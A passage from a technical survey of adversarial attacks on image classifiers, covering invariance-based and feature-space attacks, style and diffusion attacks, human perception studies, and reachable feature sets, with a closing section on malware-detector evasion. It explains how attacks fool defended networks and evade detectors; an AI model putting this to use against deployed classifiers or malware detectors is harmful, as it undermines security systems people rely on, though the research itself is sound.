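The dimension count shows that many inputs share the same final features, but not what those inputs look like. They might all be the original picture plus invisible noise. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) examined this in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* using an invertible network, which outputs as many numbers as it receives. For ImageNet, the network classifies using only the first 1,000 outputs, which are the logits. It classified ImageNet images about as well as VGG-19, with an error rate of 29.5% compared with 28.7%.

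Invertibility makes the attack a simple calculation. The researchers combined the logits from one image with the unused numbers from another, then ran the network backwards. The result looked like the image that supplied the unused numbers, but its 1,000 class probabilities were identical to those of the image that supplied the logits. They report that they could combine almost any content with any set of logits. They also attacked an ordinary ResNet-152 by gradient descent to check whether the problem was specific to invertible networks. They found the same failure, though the logits matched only approximately.

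The paper's abstract describes this as changing an image "without changing the hidden activations", which is too strong, because two different images can't have all the same activations in an invertible network. The numbers from which the network computes its answer did stay fixed. The researchers blame the standard training loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to pick the right label but not for using all the evidence. To fix this, they train a second classifier to predict the label from the unused numbers, and train the network to make that impossible. They prove that this helps, but the proof assumes, among other things, that an attack does not make the unused numbers more informative about the label.

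These pictures are not generalised adversarial examples, because the image whose logits they share has a different true label.

Feather and colleagues borrowed the term "metamer" from vision science, where it describes stimuli that differ physically but look the same to people. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activations as a natural image at a chosen stage of a network. To make one, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the activations matched. They accepted the result only if the activations matched far more closely than those of random image pairs and the network gave both images the same label.

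People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Feather and colleagues tested ten networks, with about 20 participants for each group of five networks. Metamers from early stages looked much like the original images. Those from the last stages often looked like noise, and people recognised them at close to the rate of guessing, while the networks classified them as reliably as the originals. Networks trained without labels gave similar results, so training with labels, which Jacobsen and colleagues blame, cannot be the whole explanation.

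Most of these invariances seem to be peculiar to each network. Other networks also failed to recognise late-stage metamers, and their success rates closely tracked those of people. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) followed this up by matching the activations of several networks at once. Other networks and image-quality measures, rather than people, judged the pictures. Late-layer metamers of single networks were still unrecognisable. Those made with four convolutional networks together were recognisable, but those made with four ordinary vision transformers were not. This is roughly what we would expect from the singular values, since a change must be ineffective in every network to leave all their features alone.

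### Robust training and invariance

A network that gives the same answer to every image within ε of x is robust to small perturbations of x, but it is wrong about any of those images whose true label differs from that answer. A network that gives every image the same answer is perfectly robust in this sense, but useless. A 2019 paper by Jacobsen and colleagues gives the example of a photograph that is labelled "tennis ball" but also contains a strawberry. Adding imperceptible noise changes the photograph by an ℓ₂ distance of 24.3, while removing the ball changes it by only 23.2. A network that withstands every perturbation up to 24.3 must therefore still answer "tennis ball" after the ball is removed.

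A less extreme example is an MNIST classifier that first turns every pixel below 0.5 black and every other pixel white. This step removes most small perturbations, which makes the classifier very robust to them. But it also removes a faint stroke with values just under 0.5, so an attacker can turn a 1 into what people read as a 4 without changing the input to the rest of the network.

To see how often this happens, the researchers altered MNIST digits to change what people see. For each digit, they searched the training images for the nearest one with a different label, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of size, and then moved the digit towards it. One version of the attack changed about 26 of the 784 pixels by any amount (an ℓ₀ limit, which counts changed pixels). The other changed every pixel by up to 0.3 (an ℓ∞ limit). Forty people labelled the results. Their most common answer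 differed from the original label for 55% of the ℓ₀ images and 21% of the ℓ∞ images. When 70% of people had to agree on the same new label, the figures fell to 48% and 14%.

The table gives the share of those successful images on which each classifier agreed with the people. An asterisk means the change exceeded the limit the defence was designed for.

| Classifier | ℓ₀ images | ℓ∞ images |
|---|---|---|
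| Undefended | 54% | 0% |
| ABS (based on a generative model of each digit) | 58% | 0% |
| ABS with black-and-white pixels | 47% | 0% |
| PGD training, ℓ∞ | 56%* | 0% |
| PGD training, ℓ₂ | 27%* | 5%* |
| Defence against ℓ₀ attacks | 38% | 0%* |

The paper concludes that robust classifiers are more vulnerable to such changes than undefended ones. The table supports this only in part. On the ℓ∞ images, the undefended classifier also scored zero, so robustness did not make the result worse. On the ℓ₀ images, two of the five defended classifiers did slightly better than the undefended one, by one or two pictures. The best evidence is in the last row, where a defence built specifically for ℓ₀ attacks fell from 54% to 38%. The evidence is stronger for the more basic finding that an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, which researchers had treated as safe for MNIST, allows changes that would lead people to label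 a picture differently.

Feather and colleagues found that adversarial training made late-stage metamers more recognisable to people, though still less so than natural images. Training on random perturbations of the same size did not help. These findings can be reconciled with those of Jacobsen and colleagues because the experiments tested different directions in pixel space. Jacobsen and colleagues moved digits a small distance towards another digit, whereas Feather and colleagues started from noise and accepted any distance. Adversarial training could remove many invariances to noise-like patterns and still add a few to meaningful strokes.

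Robustness was also a poor predictor of the invariances that remain. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and the recognisability of metamers was weak (0.31) and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, were about equally robust, but people recognised the metamers of one much better than those of the other. Robustness to small perturbations is therefore weak evidence of how a network responds to large changes in directions to which it is barely sensitive.

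### Similar pictures with different features

The clearest demonstration of sensitivity in hidden layers comes from Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*. Their attack, which pulls a source image's features towards those of a guide image, solves

minimise ‖T(x_source + δ) − T(x_guide)‖² subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 10/255.

At that limit, people can hardly see any change, and the altered picture shows no trace of the guide. The attack never uses class labels. Yet when it matched features at the second-to-last layer of CaffeNet, a network similar to AlexNet, CaffeNet gave the altered picture the guide's label for 95 of 100 random pairs and never the source's. With other networks and datasets, the figure was 97% to 100%.

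The altered image's features had moved nearly all the way to the guide's. The table shows the remaining distance between the two as a share of the original distance between source and guide.

| Layer | Activations | Limit 5/255 | Limit 10/255 | Limit 25/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second convolution | 186,624 | 79% | 66% | 45% |
| Second normalisation | 43,264 | 80% | 66% | 45% |
| Second-to-last layer | 4,096 | 32% | 12% | 5% |

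Matching the guide is easiest at the late layer, which has far fewer activations than the 154,587 values in CaffeNet's input. But the number of activations doesn't explain the pattern by itself, since the second normalisation has less than a quarter as many as the second convolution and is no easier to match. At the late layer, the altered images' features were also among those of real pictures. In 71% of cases, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours among the training images.

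The Jacobian explains only part of the disagreement. When Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with its linear approximation around the source image and repeated the search, the features stayed at least 80% of the original distance from the guide. A perturbation of 10/255 is evidently large enough to switch many ReLUs on and off, so the singular values at x understate how far an attacker can move the features within an ordinary pixel limit.

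Untrained networks show this sensitivity too. With random weights whose filters were perpendicular to one another, the remaining distance at the late layer was again 12% for a limit of 10/255, and with ordinary random weights it was 26%. Sabour and colleagues suggest that the architecture may be responsible. However, the attack often failed on small or hand-drawn images, such as those in MNIST and CIFAR-10, unless they loosened the pixel limit until traces of the guide became visible.

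Vision transformers show both kinds of mismatch. *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* (2024) reports images that people can't tell apart but whose embeddings (the transformer's final list of features) are very different, and images of quite different things whose embeddings are almost identical. The effect appeared for all the images tested. Because the mismatch is in the embeddings themselves, it affects every classifier that takes them as input.

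### Concepts that share directions

Stevinson and colleagues propose a mechanism for some of this sensitivity. A network often represents more concepts than a layer has dimensions, which is called superposition. ResNet-18, for example, has to distinguish 1,000 ImageNet classes with 512 features. The directions for these concepts can't all be perpendicular, so evidence for one concept also raises or lowers the scores of others.

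Suppose four classes share two dimensions, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Classes 1 and 3 point in opposite directions, so the score for class 1 is the evidence for class 1 minus the evidence for class 3. Likewise, the score for class 2 is the evidence for class 2 minus the evidence for class 4. An input with evidence (0.60, 0.40, 0.20, 0.20) gives class 1 a score of 0.40 and class 2 a score of 0.20. An attacker then changes each number by 0.06, to (0.54, 0.46, 0.26, 0.14). Class 1 still has the most evidence, so the true label is the same, but its score has fallen to 0.28 while that of class 2 has risen to 0.32. Half of the effect came from changing the evidence for classes 3 and 4, which seem irrelevant. If each class had its own dimension, the same change would not have altered the answer.

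In small artificial networks of this kind, the theory predicts the best perturbation from the weights alone. The perturbations that PGD found pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 means the same direction), compared with 0 for random directions. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. The theory also accounts for how often attacks transfer between networks. They transferred 98% of the time when the training data forced both networks to arrange their concepts alike, and 5% of the time when the data allowed different arrangements.

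The evidence from real image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the head, then used the head's weights to predict how each attack would shift the scores of classes not involved in it. The correlation between predicted and actual shifts was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, but 0.16 when it had ten. The model with the two-dimensional layer was only 59% accurate, compared with 89% for the one with ten dimensions. In models without the narrow layer, stronger weight decay, which penalises large weights, also raised the correlation, apparently because the network then used fewer of its dimensions.

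A high correlation shows that attacks follow the geometry of the head, but not how much smaller the vulnerability would be without superposition. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary. Their main experiments also concern the last layer, where the weights directly give the class directions. They don't explain how a perturbation of a few grey levels grows on its way to that layer. Sabour and colleagues' results with random networks suggest that part of this growth doesn't depend on learned concepts.

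## Attacks that limit the change in features instead of pixels

A feature-bounded attack limits which hidden activations may change and by how much, but sets no fixed limit on the pixels. The limit on activations is meant to keep the picture recognisable. Researchers at Purdue University have published two such attacks. One changes an image's style, and the other gives each activation its own permitted range. Both normally limit the activations of a separate network, so a change that is small in that network may still be large in the features of the classifier under attack.

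### Changing an image's style

*Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack* adapts a method from style transfer, which can repaint a portrait in the style of van Gogh. A convolutional layer outputs channels, each a grid of activations with one value per position in the image. The mean and standard deviation of a channel's activations capture much of the image's style, while the pattern of high and low values captures its content. The attack rescales the means and standard deviations but keeps the pattern.

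The attack needs an encoder E, which turns an image into activations, and a decoder G, which turns activations back into an image. The encoder is the first part of a pretrained VGG-19. To train the decoder, the researchers took pairs of images from the same class. For each pair, they rescaled every channel of the first image's activations to match the mean and spread of that channel in the second's, and trained the decoder to turn the result into a picture. Training penalised the decoder if the picture's activations differed from the ones it had received, or if their means and spreads differed from those of the second image. The researchers assumed that two images of the same class share their content and differ only in style, so the decoder would learn how differences in style appear in pixels. This is a strong assumption, because two photographs of spaniels, for example, also differ in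 pose and background.

During the attack, the encoder and decoder stay fixed. In a channel with mean μ, each activation B becomes

p · (B − μ) + q · μ,

where the attacker chooses p and q for each channel. The limit applies to the logarithms of these factors. It is ln 1.5 for untargeted attacks, so p and q lie between 2/3 and 1.5, and ln 2 for targeted ones, so they lie between 1/2 and 2. The decoder turns the rescaled activations into a picture, and the classifier under attack labels it. The gradient of the classifier's loss then passes back through the decoder to the factors, which the attacker adjusts. An extra penalty discourages factors that the decoder can't render faithfully.

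For example, a channel with the activations (3, 6, 9, 18) has a mean of 9. If q is 1.5 and p is 2/3, they become (9.5, 11.5, 13.5, 19.5). All four have risen, but the gaps between them keep their proportions. VGG-19 has 512 channels at the layer used for ImageNet, so the attacker chooses only 1,024 factors, compared with an image's 150,528 pixel values. But each factor affects the whole picture. In another version of the attack, which works about as well, the attacker supplies several example images and may use any weighted average of their means and spreads.

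The paper writes its general problem as

maximise L(G(a(E(x))), y) over all permitted a,

where a is the change to the activations. Pixel attacks are a special case. If E and G return their input unchanged and a adds a perturbation no larger than ε, this is the problem that PGD tries to solve. The formula covers so much because it leaves the set of permitted changes open. Replacing a dog's activations with a cat's would also fit, so it is the choice of permitted changes that determines whether people will notice the attack, as the paper acknowledges.

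### What the reported distances measure

The table gives the ℓ₂ distances behind the paper's finding that the style attack moves the pixels much further than PGD does, but does not move the features much further. The attacked networks had defences against pixel attacks. "Decoder only" means the decoder reconstructed the picture from unchanged activations. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy against robustness.

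| Images | Pixels: PGD | Pixels: decoder only | Pixels: style attack | Features: PGD | Features: decoder only | Features: style attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 1.04 | 1.05 | 2.01 | 53.78 | 36.52 | 41.83 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD training | 1.51 | 1.85 | 4.08 | 41.71 | 25.13 | 43.38 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 1.47 | 1.85 | 4.72 | 37.89 | 25.15 | 46.43 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 9.24 | 44.67 | 54.89 | 227 | 214 | 236 |
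| ImageNet, targeted | 19.48 | 44.98 | 69.07 | 375 | 193 | 283 |

The style attack moved images about two to six times as far as PGD in pixel space. On ImageNet, much of that distance comes from the decoder, since reconstructing a photograph without attacking it moved it by about 45. In feature space, the style attack moved images between 25% less and 23% more than PGD.

The feature distances in the table don't show that the attack is small in feature space. Before comparing two images, the researchers subtracted the mean of each channel from its activations and divided by the spread, using each image's own values. This removes differences in mean and spread, which are the only things the attack changes. In the example above, (3, 6, 9, 18) and (9.5, 11.5, 13.5, 19.5) both become (−1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60), so the measured distance is zero, although the two lists are 9.7 apart. With a perfect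 decoder, every style attack would score zero on this measure, however large its factors. The distances in the table therefore reflect the decoder's errors and other side effects.

They also come from VGG-19's activations rather than those of the attacked networks. In the attacked networks, the last layer's features still have to change enough to overcome the true class's margin.

### Tests on people, defences and detectors

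To test whether people notice the changes, the researchers showed participants 50 pairs of pictures, each with an original and its attacked version, for three seconds per pair and asked them to choose the realistic one. Ten people judged each pair, and 110 took part across several attack strengths. On average, 41.9% chose the attacked picture, and the researchers conclude that the attack is largely imperceptible. But people who saw no difference would choose it half the time, and in 500 independent guesses the share would rarely fall below about 46%. Participants therefore noticed the changes some of the time, though they are hard to spot in three seconds.

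Other participants compared pictures from the style attack and PGD, both made to fool an ImageNet network that combines adversarial training with feature denoising, which smooths the activations between layers. They preferred PGD's pictures by 60% to 40%, but the style attack fooled the network 88% of the time and PGD only 58%. On an undefended ResNet-50, at least 67% preferred the style attack's pictures to those of four other attacks that also have no pixel limit.

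The next table gives the accuracy of five defended networks.

| Defence | Unaltered | Decoder only | PGD | Style attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with domain adaptation (SVHN) | 84.84% | 84.81% | 52.84% | 2.56% |
| PGD training (CIFAR-10) | 77.84% | 77.35% | 41.43% | 7.05% |
| TRADES (CIFAR-10) | 84.97% | 84.01% | 54.02% | 8.64% |
| Pixel-DP, a certified defence (CIFAR-10) | 44.3% | 50.0% | 30.7% | 0.0% |
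| Feature denoising (ImageNet, untargeted) | 51.25% | 54.00% | 12.50% | 1.25% |

The style attack reduced every network's accuracy to below 9%. Decoding alone never lowered a network's accuracy by more than one percentage point, so the decoder's errors did not cause the misclassifications.

These results show that robustness to small pixel changes didn't carry over to large changes in style, even ones that people find hard to spot. Training on style-attacked images helped only modestly. The results don't contradict the robustness that other researchers had reported for the defences, because those reports cover only small pixel changes and the style attack makes larger ones. On the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, it changed some pixel values by 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, while PGD changed none by more than 0.03. *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack by Style Perturbation* (Xu, Tao and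 colleagues, 2021), the published version of the paper, shows a photograph of a spaniel in which the largest change is 121 of 255 levels.

The researchers also tried two detectors. One, called O2, adds random noise to an image and checks how the activations just before the logits respond. On CIFAR-10 it flagged 99.61% of PGD's images but only 0.04% of the style attack's, which is below its false-alarm rate of 0.95% on unaltered images. On ImageNet it flagged 25.30% of the style attack's images, with a false-alarm rate of 19.20%. According to the paper, O2 should in theory have worked because it examines features. One possible explanation is that noise disrupts the precise pattern of small pixel changes that PGD relies on, but not a change in colour tone. The other detector compares an image's activations with those of its nearest neighbours in the training data. On ResNet-18 it caught 5.42%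 of the style attack's images and only 11.32% of PGD's, so evading it is weak evidence that an attack is hard to detect.

### A separate range for each activation

A change of style affects the whole picture, which makes it easier to notice. Xu, Tao and Zhang try to make more local changes in *Bounded Adversarial Attack on Deep Content Features* by limiting how much individual activations can change. Their attack, D2B, has no decoder. Like PGD, it follows the gradient back to the pixels, but it limits only the change in a reference network's activations.

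They first tried to limit activations in the same way as pixels. *D2B* (Xu, Tao and Zhang, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, gives the example of an activation that ranges from 0 to 1,000 across the training images. A limit of 10% of that range lets a value of 500 move anywhere between 400 and 600. The resulting pictures looked unnatural, even with a limit of 2%. Pixel values all measure the same thing, but activations do not. For some neurons (the units that produce the activations), a small change corresponds to a visible change in the picture, while for others a far larger change makes almost no difference. The significance of a change also depends on the neuron's starting value. A rise of 0.5 from 1 is substantial if many training images give the neuron a value near 1, but the same rise from 4 may mean little if hardly any image reaches 4.

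D2B therefore measures each change in percentiles. Let C(v) be the share of training images for which a neuron's activation is at most v. An activation that starts at v may move to any value v′ with

|C(v′) − C(v)| ≤ ε.

Suppose a neuron's activations follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and ε is 0.10. An activation of 0 is at the 50th percentile, so it may move between the 40th and 60th percentiles, or from −0.25 to 0.25. An activation of 1.04 is at the 85th percentile, so it may move between the 75th and 95th, or from 0.67 to 1.64. The second range is almost twice as wide because activations near 1.04 are rarer among the training images than activations near 0.

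The position of the limit within a layer also matters. Xu and colleagues compared several positions in one block of an adversarially trained ResNet-152. Limiting the values after the ReLU gave poor pictures. The ReLU turns both −0.1 and −5 into 0, so a drop from one to the other counts as no change, although it may require a large change in the pixels. Limiting the values just before the ReLU worked better, and most of the change fell on the dog in the picture instead of the background.

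A ResNet block also adds the output of a main path of convolutions to that of a shortcut that bypasses them. When the limit applied only to the main path, the shortcut was unconstrained and the pictures looked unnatural. Limiting the two paths separately was still worse than limiting their sum, because two permitted changes can add up to one that is too large. A feature limit thus works only if it covers everything that reaches the later layers.

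To keep each activation within its range, D2B adds a penalty to the loss that rises steeply near the edge of the range. Clipping an activation at the edge cuts off the gradient through that neuron and, in the researchers' tests, did not keep the activations within their limits.

The table shows untargeted attacks on the adversarially trained ResNet-152. An attack succeeds if the true label is no longer among the network's top five predictions. BIM is PGD without the random start, here with an ℓ∞ limit of 4% of the pixel range. The percentage after D2B is the permitted change as a share of the average percentile change that BIM caused. The last column gives the largest change in any activation, in percentile points, at each of three layers of the reference network.

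| Attack | Success | Pixel ℓ∞ | Pixel ℓ₂ | Largest percentile change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 58% | 0.04 | 14.49 | 65, 82, 89 |
| D2B, 10% | 61% | 0.11 | 6.65 | 6, 8, 9 |
| D2B, 20% | 86% | 0.24 | 15.43 | 13, 16, 17 |
| D2B, 40% | 97% | 0.22 | 21.84 | 26, 33, 35 |

At the 10% setting, D2B succeeded about as often as BIM with less than half the ℓ₂ pixel distance and about a tenth of the percentile change. The extreme activations that BIM caused were therefore not necessary for success. However, these feature changes were measured in the reference network. Xu and colleagues found that using a reference network separate from the attacked one worked best, partly because the attacked network may have no suitable layer. Their results don't show how far D2B moves the attacked network's features.

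In the human study, participants saw an original and an attacked picture for five seconds and chose the one that looked unreal. They mistook D2B's picture for the real one in 42% of pairs at the 10% setting and 36% at the 40% setting. To match the 36% figure, BIM needed a limit of 2%, at which its attacks succeeded only 37% of the time. An attack on colour and texture that always succeeded passed as real in only 4% of pairs. The paper describes D2B as imperceptible, but at the 40% setting participants identified the altered picture 64% of the time.

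### Editing features inside a decoder

Čermák and Adam (2021), in *Adversarial examples by perturbing high-level features in intermediate decoder layers*, also change features but keep a distance between pictures as the quantity to minimise. They cut a generator's decoder into two parts, G₁ and G₂, and add a perturbation p between them:

minimise distance(G₂(G₁(z) + p), x) subject to misclassification,

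where z is the latent code of the picture x. If G₁ does nothing, this is an attack on the latent code. If G₂ does nothing, it is an ordinary pixel attack. The features are the generator's in either case, and nothing limits how far they move.

For ImageNet, the search starts from a picture of broccoli and moves towards a picture of an animal, while the classifier's label must stay "broccoli". Every intermediate picture is therefore misclassified, so the attack can fail only by ending too far from the animal. In the final pictures, a dog's fur had a different texture and a bird's beak was longer or thicker. The evidence is a few hand-picked animals, with no human study.

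Perturbing an earlier decoder layer produced coarser changes. When the perturbation entered at the first intermediate layer, one bird turned completely black against a uniform background. At the third layer, the changes were almost as fine as pixel noise. The style attack showed the same pattern in its encoder, but in reverse order because deep encoder layers correspond to early decoder layers. With a shallow encoder it mostly changed colours, and with a deeper one it also changed outlines and textures.

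The shape of the limit determines which of these changes an attack can make. The style attack can recolour a whole scene but can't alter only a dog's ear, since each factor applies to an entire channel, while D2B can alter the ear but may have to leave the scene's colours almost unchanged. Each limit allows changes that the other forbids, and no common scale exists for making them equally strict. The best available comparison, made by D2B's own researchers, uses settings at which people judged the two attacks' images to be roughly equally realistic. One version of the style attack succeeded 66% of the time against the adversarially trained ResNet-152, compared with 97% for D2B at its 40% setting.

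A decoder restricts the attacker further, because it can produce only certain images. On MNIST, Čermák and Adam's attack needed an average ℓ₂ distance of 15.28 to fool an undefended network, compared with 7.85 for CW, which can change any pixel. The gap was smaller on an adversarially trained network, where the distances were 22.78 and 17.36. But their changes followed the edges of the digits and were harder to detect in the least significant bits of the pixel values, although CW also preserved the pattern in those bits when it attacked the adversarially trained network.

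Even if the decoder is inaccurate, a measured success is real, because the classifier receives the decoded picture. But the picture's actual activations may lie outside the feature limit even when the attacker chose activations within it. *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack* therefore requires E(G(B)), the activations of the decoded picture, to stay close to B on average, but this doesn't guarantee that they are close for the particular B an attacker picks. D2B avoids the problem by computing the activations from the pixels at every step.

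### Diffusion-based attacks

Many recent attacks without a pixel limit use a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture over many small steps. The attacker encodes a photograph, adds some noise, alters the noisy code and lets the generator finish the picture. Because the generator has learned what photographs look like, the result usually looks like one. Another reason to leave pixel space, according to Shaar and colleagues, is that pixel attacks tend to rely on fine patterns that resizing and cropping disturb.

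*ScoreAdv* (2025) adds a perturbation after each denoising step, following the attacked network's gradient towards a chosen label. If the generated image has to keep the content of a reference image, the method also uses a saliency map, which marks the regions that most affect a classifier's output.

*IDATA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) alters the code once, at step 20 of 50. It changes only the low-frequency part, which holds overall shapes and colours, and penalises large values of LPIPS, a measure of visual difference. LPIPS compares the activations of another trained network, so the penalty acts as a soft feature limit. *IDATA* also makes each step exactly reversible, so it can recalculate intermediate results during the backward pass instead of storing them. This cut peak memory from 37.9 to 13.1 GB.

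They used ResNet-50 as the surrogate to make adversarial versions of 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures, then tested them on ten other networks. Those networks misclassified about 11% of the unaltered pictures, and the table gives the share they misclassified after each attack. DI-FGSM limits the change in pixels, and the other three attacks use diffusion models.

| Attack | VGG-19 | ConvNeXt | Vision transformer (ViT-B) | Average of ten | LPIPS |
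|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI-FGSM | 75.8% | 26.4% | 18.4% | 40.5% | 0.143 |
| ACA | 67.7% | 53.0% | 57.0% | 60.5% | 0.378 |
| DiffAttack | 75.6% | 59.0% | 51.2% | 60.9% | 0.137 |
| IDATA | 78.8% | 62.2% | 53.7% | 62.7% | 0.133 |

The diffusion attacks had little or no advantage over DI-FGSM on VGG-19, which is an older convolutional network like the surrogate. But they fooled ConvNeXt and the transformer two to three times as often as DI-FGSM did. The differences among the diffusion attacks are much smaller.

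Pan and colleagues also tested purification defences, which clean an image before it reaches the classifier. With a different surrogate, a defence called DiffPure lowered DI-FGSM's success rate by 52.4 percentage points and IDATA's by 6.8. Purification is good at removing small, noise-like changes, but IDATA's changes are large and smooth. Four adversarially trained networks misclassified 62.8% of IDATA's pictures on average, compared with 29.5% of DI-FGSM's. All four are variants of Inception, an old convolutional design, and even ConvNeXt dates from 2022, so these tests don't show how well IDATA, a 2026 attack, works against vision systems from the same year.

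The paper claims that restricting the changes to low frequencies improves transfer, but this conflicts with its own test of the separate components, in which adding the restriction lowered the average success rate from 67.3% to 65.0%. The restriction also made the changes less visible, lowering LPIPS from 0.159 to 0.138. It might still improve transfer at equal visibility, but the test did not hold visibility constant.

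### Whether the true label survives

A loose feature limit lets the attacker change what the picture shows. If an untargeted attack turns one breed of dog into another and the classifier predicts the new breed, the prediction is correct. Čermák and Adam chose broccoli as their target to avoid such trivial successes. Xu and colleagues require the true label to leave the top five predictions, which probably excludes many of them too, because a network given a slightly altered spaniel is likely to keep "spaniel" in its top five. The problem is less likely to affect the style attack's untargeted results on CIFAR-10, since a change of colour seldom turns a car into a ship. The risk is greater on ImageNet, where some classes, such as "green lizard", differ from others mainly in colour or texture.

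The human studies of the style attack and D2B don't establish whether the altered pictures still show the original class, because participants judged only which picture looked real. A convincing photograph of the wrong breed would score well in such a study. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* used a more relevant test, in which online workers named the digit in each picture.

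*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) defines an unrestricted adversarial example as an altered picture that people most often give the same label as the original but the network gives a different one. People must also rate altered pictures, on average, as about as real as unaltered ones. The definition explicitly allows attacks that limit the change in a learned latent space, as long as they don't directly limit the change in pixels.

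Fazlija and colleagues then tested the realism of six attacks with 346 participants, who each rated 50 real and 50 altered pictures from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Three of the attacks change colours, and three, including DiffAttack and ACA, use diffusion models. A study can fail to find a difference because it is too small, so they required evidence that the average ratings of real and altered pictures were within 0.2 points. None of the six attacks met this standard.

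IDATA's pictures may well be noticeable too, since its LPIPS score is almost the same as DiffAttack's. Pan and colleagues did no human study to check this. The comparison is inexact because Fazlija and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which requires larger changes than an ordinary network. Their participants also did not name the objects in the pictures, so the ratings provide no evidence on whether the six attacks preserve the true label.

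## Which feature changes an attacker can produce

Every attack described so far produces an image, which the network processes from the first layer onwards. An attacker who could edit a hidden layer could add any change r to the activations at the cut, so the head would receive T(x) + r instead of T(x + δ). This attacker is mostly hypothetical, since anyone who can edit activations in a running network can probably change its answer directly. But researchers do edit activations, for example to train a network or test its head, and their results apply to real attackers only if some image produces the same features.

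### The reachable set

The reachable set of an image x contains the features of every image that the attacker may submit:

{T(x + δ) : δ is permitted}.

Suppose an image has two pixels, x = (0.5, 0.4), and the first layer has two ReLU units that output max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), so T(x) = (0.1, 0). If the attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.1, the difference x₁ − x₂ can take any value from −0.1 to 0.3. The features are then either (a, 0), with a between 0 and 0.3, or (0, b), with b between 0 and 0.1. The reachable set is therefore two line segments that meet at (0, 0).

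The smallest ball around T(x) that covers both segments has a radius of 0.2, but an attacker can produce almost none of the points in it. For example, no image has the features (0.1, 0.1), because the two units can't both be positive, or (0.1, −0.1), because a ReLU never outputs a negative number.

Now suppose the head outputs "cat" if the two features add up to less than 0.35, and "dog" otherwise. Every permitted image gives a sum of at most 0.3, so the attacker can't change the output. Someone who edits the activations could change it to "dog", because (0.24, 0.14) lies inside the ball and adds up to 0.38. A defender who requires the same output throughout the ball would reject this head, although no permitted image changes its output.

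Robustness throughout the ball is stricter than necessary here, but it guarantees robustness to every permitted image if the ball covers the reachable set. A ball too small to cover that set gives no such guarantee. If the head switches to "dog" at a sum of 0.28 and the defender checks only a radius of 0.1, the head passes the check because the largest sum in the ball is about 0.24. But the permitted image (0.6, 0.3) has the features (0.3, 0), which sum to 0.3, so the head outputs "dog".

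A defender can find a ball that contains the reachable set without listing every point in the set. In the example, the layer's Lipschitz constant is √2 and the largest permitted perturbation has an ℓ₂ size of about 0.14, so the features can move by at most 0.2. Attacks can't establish this bound, because they only find points in the reachable set and can't rule out others further away.

How much of a ball is reachable in a real network depends on the layer. The first convolution of ResNet-18 is linear, so the changes that pixels can cause in its output before the ReLU span at most 150,528 of 802,816 dimensions, or three sixteenths. On average, at least thirteen sixteenths of the squared length of a random edit at this layer lies in directions that no change to the pixels can produce. This average doesn't apply to an edit optimised to fool the head, but such an edit can also include unreachable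 directions because nothing restricts it to the reachable ones.

Counting dimensions rules out very few feature changes at ResNet-18's last hidden layer, which has only 512 features. Reachable sets at late layers also seem to be large, since Sabour and colleagues used hardly visible pixel changes to move an image's features most of the way to those of a random guide image. A ball that covers such a reachable set would probably include the features of many unaltered images from other classes, and no accurate head can give them all the same label. So at a late layer of an undefended network, it may be impossible for any accurate head to be robust throughout such a ball.

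The last-layer threshold m/‖w_y − w_j‖ is likewise only a lower limit on the feature change an image attack needs, because the permitted images may not include one that changes the features by that much in the right direction.

### Malware and side effects

Malware researchers choose their features by hand, and they had to work out early on which feature changes an attacker can produce, because the attacker needs a working program. Pierazzi and colleagues formalised the problem and listed four kinds of constraint on a real attack. The attacker has only certain changes available, such as adding code but not removing it. The altered program must still do what it did before. It must look plausible to someone who inspects it. The attack must also survive preprocessing, such as a tool that strips out unused code. For images, pixel values must stay in range, the picture must keep its content and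 look natural, and the perturbation may have to survive compression.

Satisfying these constraints usually changes features that the attacker did not mean to change. Pierazzi and colleagues call them side-effect features. If the attacker aims for the features x + δ, the finished program has the features x + δ + s, where s is the sum of the side effects. For example, adding a call to an Android function may also require adding valid arguments and imports, which the detector may count as features too.

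Suppose a linear detector gives an app a score of 1.2 and flags any app with a score above zero. Adding a feature with a weight of −1.5 would lower the score to −0.3, and the app would pass. But if the code that provides this feature also needs an import with a weight of 0.5, that side effect raises the score to 0.2 and the detector still flags the app. If the import's weight is −0.4 instead, the score falls to −0.7. Side effects don't follow the gradient, so they can raise or lower the score. They can't improve on the strongest attack that the feature constraints allow, because that attack already has the lowest score possible under those constraints.

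Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a working attack can exist only if some feature change fools the detector while meeting the constraints that every realistic object meets. As with the covering ball, if nothing in the larger set fools the detector, no real file does. The converse, which they also prove, requires that the attacker can produce every permitted feature change with a working program. They note that image attackers meet this requirement for pixels, which they can set independently, but the example of the two ReLU units shows that they don't meet it for hidden activations.

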